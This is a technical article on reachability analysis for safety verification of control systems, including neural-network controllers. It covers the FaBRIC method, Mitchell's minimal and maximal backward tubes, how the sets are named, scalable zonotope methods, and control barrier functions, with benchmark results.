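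### FaBRIC: meeting in the middle

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward reachability. A ReLU network controls the systems it studies, and a disturbance can affect each step. The paper distinguishes the states that **may** reach a set X in t steps, under at least one possible disturbance, from those that **must** reach it, whatever the disturbance. If we treat the disturbance as the input, these are Mitchell's maximal and minimal backward reach sets. FaBRIC uses the "may" set for obstacles and the "must" set for goals. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a short paper by the same researchers from January 2026, had defined only the "must" set and used it for both. Taken literally, that definition would leave out a state from which only some disturbances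 lead to an obstacle. The optimisation problem proposed in that paper did allow for any possible disturbance, so the computation did not share this flaw.

To find an outer approximation, the March version searches for the smallest and largest values of each state variable among the states whose successors can lie in X. This search requires only a forward description of the network. The resulting box becomes the new search region, and the process repeats until the box stops shrinking appreciably. For an inner approximation, the algorithm proposes a smaller box and uses forward analysis to check that every state in it ends up in the goal.

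FaBRIC divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the obstacle or goal. A system avoids the obstacle if two conditions hold:

- None of the forward sets up to step F touches the obstacle.
- The forward set at step F contains no state that may reach the obstacle within the remaining B steps.

Proving that the system reaches its goal requires the forward set at step F to lie entirely inside an inner approximation of the "must" set. Because backward steps usually take more computation, Akinwande and colleagues ran at least three quarters of the steps in the forward direction.

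They tested the method on a cart (TORA), a simplified car (Unicycle) and a rotating aircraft (Attitude), each with three sizes of controller. These are the times for the largest controllers, in seconds:

| Benchmark | State variables | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, avoiding the obstacle | FaBRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3.29 | 8.92 | 16.70 |
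| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

FaBRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as forward analysis alone on Unicycle across the three controller sizes, though only three of the fifty steps were backward. But FaBRIC needs a separate run for each of the two properties that a single forward run checks. Counting both runs, it was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on Unicycle, but took about twice as long as forward analysis on Attitude and roughly eight times as long on TORA.

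The backward sets improved more clearly. Over five backward steps on Attitude, the refined outer boxes had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of those from Rober and colleagues' method, and took less time to compute. Part of that gap arose because the older method often exceeded the 900-second limit on each solver call, which left it with looser bounds. On TORA, where both methods finished within seven seconds, the new boxes were about 3.5 times smaller but took roughly four to five times as long.

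## How later work has used and revised the distinctions

### When a control and a disturbance act together

Many safety problems involve both a control and a disturbance. Mitchell remarks that his negative results also apply to these problems, and this follows from the single-input case. If the disturbance can take only one value, the system effectively has only a control, so every counterexample with one input is also a counterexample with two.

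With one input, it matters whether we fix the time before or after the input. Adding a second input means it also matters which input we fix first.

Suppose a car must stay less than one metre from the centre of its lane, and its sideways position x follows dx/dt = u + w. The driver chooses u between −2 and 2 metres per second, and a crosswind w varies between −1 and 1. A driver who watches the road can stay in the lane indefinitely by steering back whenever the car strays half a metre. If the driver must choose the whole steering signal in advance, no signal is safe whatever the wind does. After one second, steady winds at full strength from the left and from the right would leave the car in positions two metres apart, so at least one of those positions is a metre or more off centre.

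The condition "for every u there is some w" describes the second driver, because it lets the disturbance depend on the whole control signal, including its future. The condition "there is some w such that, for every u" errs the other way by letting the control depend on the future of the wind. Researchers avoid both with a *non-anticipative strategy*. This is a rule β that assigns a disturbance signal β[u] to each control signal u, with the restriction that if two control signals agree up to some time, the responses agree up to that time too. The disturbance can then react to what the control has done and is doing, but not to what it will do. The minimal backward tube of T becomes:

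- All states z such that **there is some** non-anticipative β such that, **for every** u, **there is some** s from 0 to t with ξ(s; z, 0, u, β[u]) in T.

Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, explains that the control doesn't have the advantage here, even though u comes after the strategy β, because β contains a response to every u. Fixing β first does let the control work out the current state and react to it, as the driver who watches the road does.

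The disturbance still has a small advantage because it is chosen with knowledge of the control's current value. This matters if dx/dt = uw, where u and w can each be −1 or 1, because the player who chooses second decides which way x moves. It doesn't matter in the lane example. Mitchell notes that when the dynamics are a sum of terms that each contain at most one input, neither player's best choice depends on the other's current choice.

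### What to call the sets

Mitchell proposed notation in 2011 to distinguish all these cases, but by 2020 he considered it cumbersome. Notation is also hard to fit in a title or an abstract, so readers couldn't tell which problem a paper on "reachability" had solved. He suggested the phrase "robust controlled backward reach tube" for the tube with two competing inputs.

Mitchell's example is a pursuit between two identical cars that drive at constant speed and have a limited turning rate. The pursuer wins if the cars come within a given distance of each other. A 1972 analysis gives the boundary of the tube almost entirely in closed form, so developers can measure the error of a new algorithm directly. In the same paper, Mitchell acknowledges that the proof of a lemma in his 2005 work with Bayen and Tomlin is circular, an error that Andre Platzer spotted. A 2002 version, which makes a slightly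 weaker claim, holds.

The new name has a drawback for safety work. "Controlled" refers to the player who drives the system towards the target, in this example the pursuer. Someone designing a collision-avoidance system controls the evader, so they can't tell from the name alone whether the tube contains states to seek or to avoid.

Wetzlinger and Althoff solved the naming problem differently. They start from Mitchell's minimal and maximal sets but name each set after its quantifiers, because they found that other authors define "minimal" and "maximal" with the quantifiers in a different order, or use "min" and "max" as shorthand for the quantifiers themselves. In an AE set, for **a**ll control signals there **e**xists a disturbance signal that takes the system into the target, so the target is something to avoid. In an EA set, there **e**xists a control signal that reaches the target under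 **a**ll disturbances, so the target is a goal. The letters don't cover the choice of time, on which Mitchell's Proposition 2 depends, so they add "time-point" or "time-interval" to specify it.

The literature now has at least four names for closely related tubes:

| Work | Name | What the input driving the system into T can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 2007 | Minimal backward reach tube | There is no such input |
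| Mitchell, 2020 | Robust controlled backward reach tube | The other input's past and present |
| Wetzlinger and Althoff | Time-interval AE backward reachable set | The other input's whole signal |
| Choi and colleagues | Inevitable backward reachable tube | The other input's past and present |

The AE tube is never smaller than the tube with non-anticipative strategies, and it can be much larger. For example, it contains even the state of a car in the centre of its lane. The AE tube is therefore a cautious test. If it contains no starting state, each starting state has a control signal that is safe without feedback, but if it does contain one, a driver who reacts may still be safe.

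### Backward sets in high dimensions

Backward methods for systems with competing inputs were slow to progress beyond the four dimensions they handled in 2007. In his 2020 paper, Mitchell contrasts two analyses of linear systems, one with a billion dimensions and no inputs and the other with twelve dimensions and adversarial inputs.

Wetzlinger and Althoff replaced the grid with polytopes and zonotopes, the shapes that forward algorithms had long used. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Ew, the AE set at a single time t is

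e^(−At)((T ⊕ −Z_W) ⊖ Z_U),

where Z_W and Z_U are the displacements that the disturbance and the control can produce by time t. The operation ⊖ keeps only the points that remain in a set under every shift in Z_U. So the formula enlarges the target by whatever the disturbance can do, shrinks it by whatever the control can do, and carries the result back in time.

The order of the quantifiers determines the order of the operations. An example is dx/dt = u + w run for one second, with the control u between −1.5 and 1.5, the disturbance w between −1 and 1, and a target from −1 to 1. When the control commits first, the target is enlarged by 1 to the interval from −2 to 2, then shrunk by 1.5, which leaves the states from −0.5 to 0.5 doomed at that time. If the disturbance had to commit first, the shrinking would come first and leave nothing of the target, so no state would be doomed at that time.

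The AE tube has no such formula, so Wetzlinger and Althoff enclose it by intersecting the tubes of selected control signals. They compared this method with a grid-based Hamilton–Jacobi solver on a four-dimensional pursuit game, and the resulting sets were similar. Their algorithm took 0.11 seconds. The solver took 2.4 seconds with 15 grid points along each axis and 197 seconds with 35 along each axis (about 1.5 million points in total).

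They then tested how the method scales on a line of trucks with three state variables each. They report analysing systems with "well over a hundred state variables", but this is true only for some kinds of set. The AE tube took 2.2 seconds with 15 variables and 70 seconds with 99, and did not finish within the 100-second limit with 150. The AE set for a single time took 84 seconds with 2,001 variables. The EA tube, which is useful for reaching goals, took 22 seconds with 300. The AE tube is the relevant one for proving that a safe control exists, so the demonstrated limit for that purpose was about a hundred variables, still far more than four.

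These results cover only linear systems. We can sometimes apply them to a nonlinear system by replacing it with a linear approximation and treating the error as a disturbance, as Wetzlinger and Althoff did for a six-variable quadrotor model. This requires a reliable bound on the error. The method also does not remove the ill-conditioning of backward sets, because the factor e^(−At) in the formula grows quickly when the system contracts strongly.

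### A use for the minimal forward tube

Mitchell's Proposition 5 left the minimal forward tube with no direct use in proving that a safe input exists, but Choi and colleagues have found one. They extend the tube to systems with a disturbance and call the result the inevitable forward tube. It contains the states for which some disturbance strategy ensures that every trajectory arriving there has already passed through the initial set. Their definition has no time limit and follows each trajectory back from its end point, whereas Mitchell's 2007 formula starts every trajectory at time 0.

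Some later work uses the tube to look for a region in which a controller can keep the system forever. A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some control keeps the system in the set for all future time. It is *robustly* control invariant if the control can do this against any disturbance strategy, except for an arbitrarily small overshoot at the boundary.

Engineers often enforce invariance with a *control barrier function*, a smooth function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. At every state in the set, some control must satisfy

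∇h · f(z, u, w) + γh ≥ 0 for every disturbance value w,

where γ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which h changes, so the condition limits how fast the system can approach the boundary. With γ = 2, h may fall by at most 2 per second where h = 1, by at most 0.2 per second where h = 0.1, and not at all on the boundary itself.

Finding such a function is difficult. The states outside the minimal backward tube of the unsafe set form the largest robustly invariant set that avoids it, but the usual Hamilton–Jacobi value functions for backward reachability don't make good barrier functions. They may have jumps unless the future is discounted, and discounting makes their value zero throughout the invariant set, so their slope there can't guide the controller. Choi and colleagues instead look back along trajectories and discount the past. The resulting function is positive inside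 the forward tube and satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is differentiable.

They prove in Theorem 1 that the inevitable forward tube is the smallest robustly control invariant set containing the initial set, provided the tube's boundary is continuously differentiable.

The reason is easiest to see without a disturbance. A state outside the tube has at least one possible past that avoids the initial set, and every state along that past is also outside the tube. So at each point on the boundary, some control moves the reversed system away from the tube or along its edge. If the boundary is smooth there, the same control moves the forward system into the tube or along its edge, as invariance requires, but at a corner it may not.

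Mitchell's planar example has such a corner. The minimal forward tube of I₃ ends in a triangle with its tip at (4, 0). From the triangle's upper edge, a system that steers down at full rate can follow the edge to the tip, but it must then leave the tube because it always moves right. A trajectory traced back from the tip can run along either edge without entering the interior, which is why the tube ends there. Rounding off I₃ would not make the tube's boundary smooth. This system eventually leaves every bounded set, so by Theorem 1 none of its bounded forward tubes can have a smooth boundary.

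This also shows why Theorem 1 doesn't contradict Proposition 5. The tube of I₃ misses T₄, yet the system leaves the tube at the tip and cannot avoid T₄. If a tube is control invariant and misses T, a safe input exists, because the controller can keep the system in the tube. That argument requires invariance, and Mitchell tested only whether the tube meets T.

A tube that intersects T is still inconclusive. Choi and colleagues give an example of a control invariant set with corners whose forward tube is larger than the set itself. If an obstacle lay in the extra part of the tube, a controller could avoid it by keeping the system in the original set.

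Corners can also appear in systems that do not always move in one direction. In another of their examples, position changes at rate v, and the velocity v changes at a rate between −1 and 1. Even when the initial set is a disc, the forward tube has two corners where trajectories must escape. For such cases they prove that any smooth, robustly invariant set containing the initial set must also contain the tube, and they look for a somewhat larger set with a smooth boundary.

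Choi and colleagues trained a neural network to find a barrier function for a disc of radius 4 inside a safe region of radius 9. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. On the boundary of the learned set, the best available rate of change of the barrier function should never be negative, but it fell to about −0.0002 at the worst point. Choi and colleagues consider the errors negligible. A formal proof of safety would still have to account for that violation and for the states between those sampled.

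### A source of definitions

The 2007 distinctions also appear in teaching material. In lecture slides, Mitchell (2008) introduced reachability by distinguishing forward from backward versions and sets from tubes, and by asking what the inputs should do. An online guide by Kuwajerwala and Chen, hosted by the University of Toronto, lists the 2007 paper as reading on reachability.

Later research papers build on the distinctions as definitions. Wetzlinger and Althoff cite Mitchell's 2007 paper for minimal reachability, maximal reachability and Proposition 2. *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability* (Mitchell, Chen and Oishi, 2012) uses the 2007 paper's maximal backward tube unchanged and adapts the minimal one. It studies a digital controller that measures the state at regular intervals and holds its input constant in between, so its minimal tube allows only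 control signals that are constant between measurements.

Their method uses both tubes. The minimal tube of the unsafe set contains the states from which the controller may be unable to avoid danger. They then treat that tube as a new target and compute its maximal tube over one sampling period. Outside this second tube, the controller can apply any input until the next measurement.

In the car example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. If its controller measures the state every half second, the car can travel 10 metres before the controller can react. The driver can therefore do anything for the next half second if the obstacle is more than 50 metres away. Between 40 and 50 metres, the controller has to rule out some choices, and at 40 metres or less a collision is unavoidable.

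Mitchell and colleagues' algorithm builds the minimal tube one sampling period at a time, and the computed tube can include states from which the system could escape. In one example, a system falls at unit speed towards two triangular obstacles while moving left or right at unit speed, and it can escape through a gap between them. The true tube is a lattice of separate diamonds, but the computed one eventually fills almost the whole region above the obstacles. Mitchell and colleagues considered using the union of the reach sets at each time instead, but rejected it because Proposition 2 of the 2007 paper had shown that such a union cannot verify safety for minimal sets.
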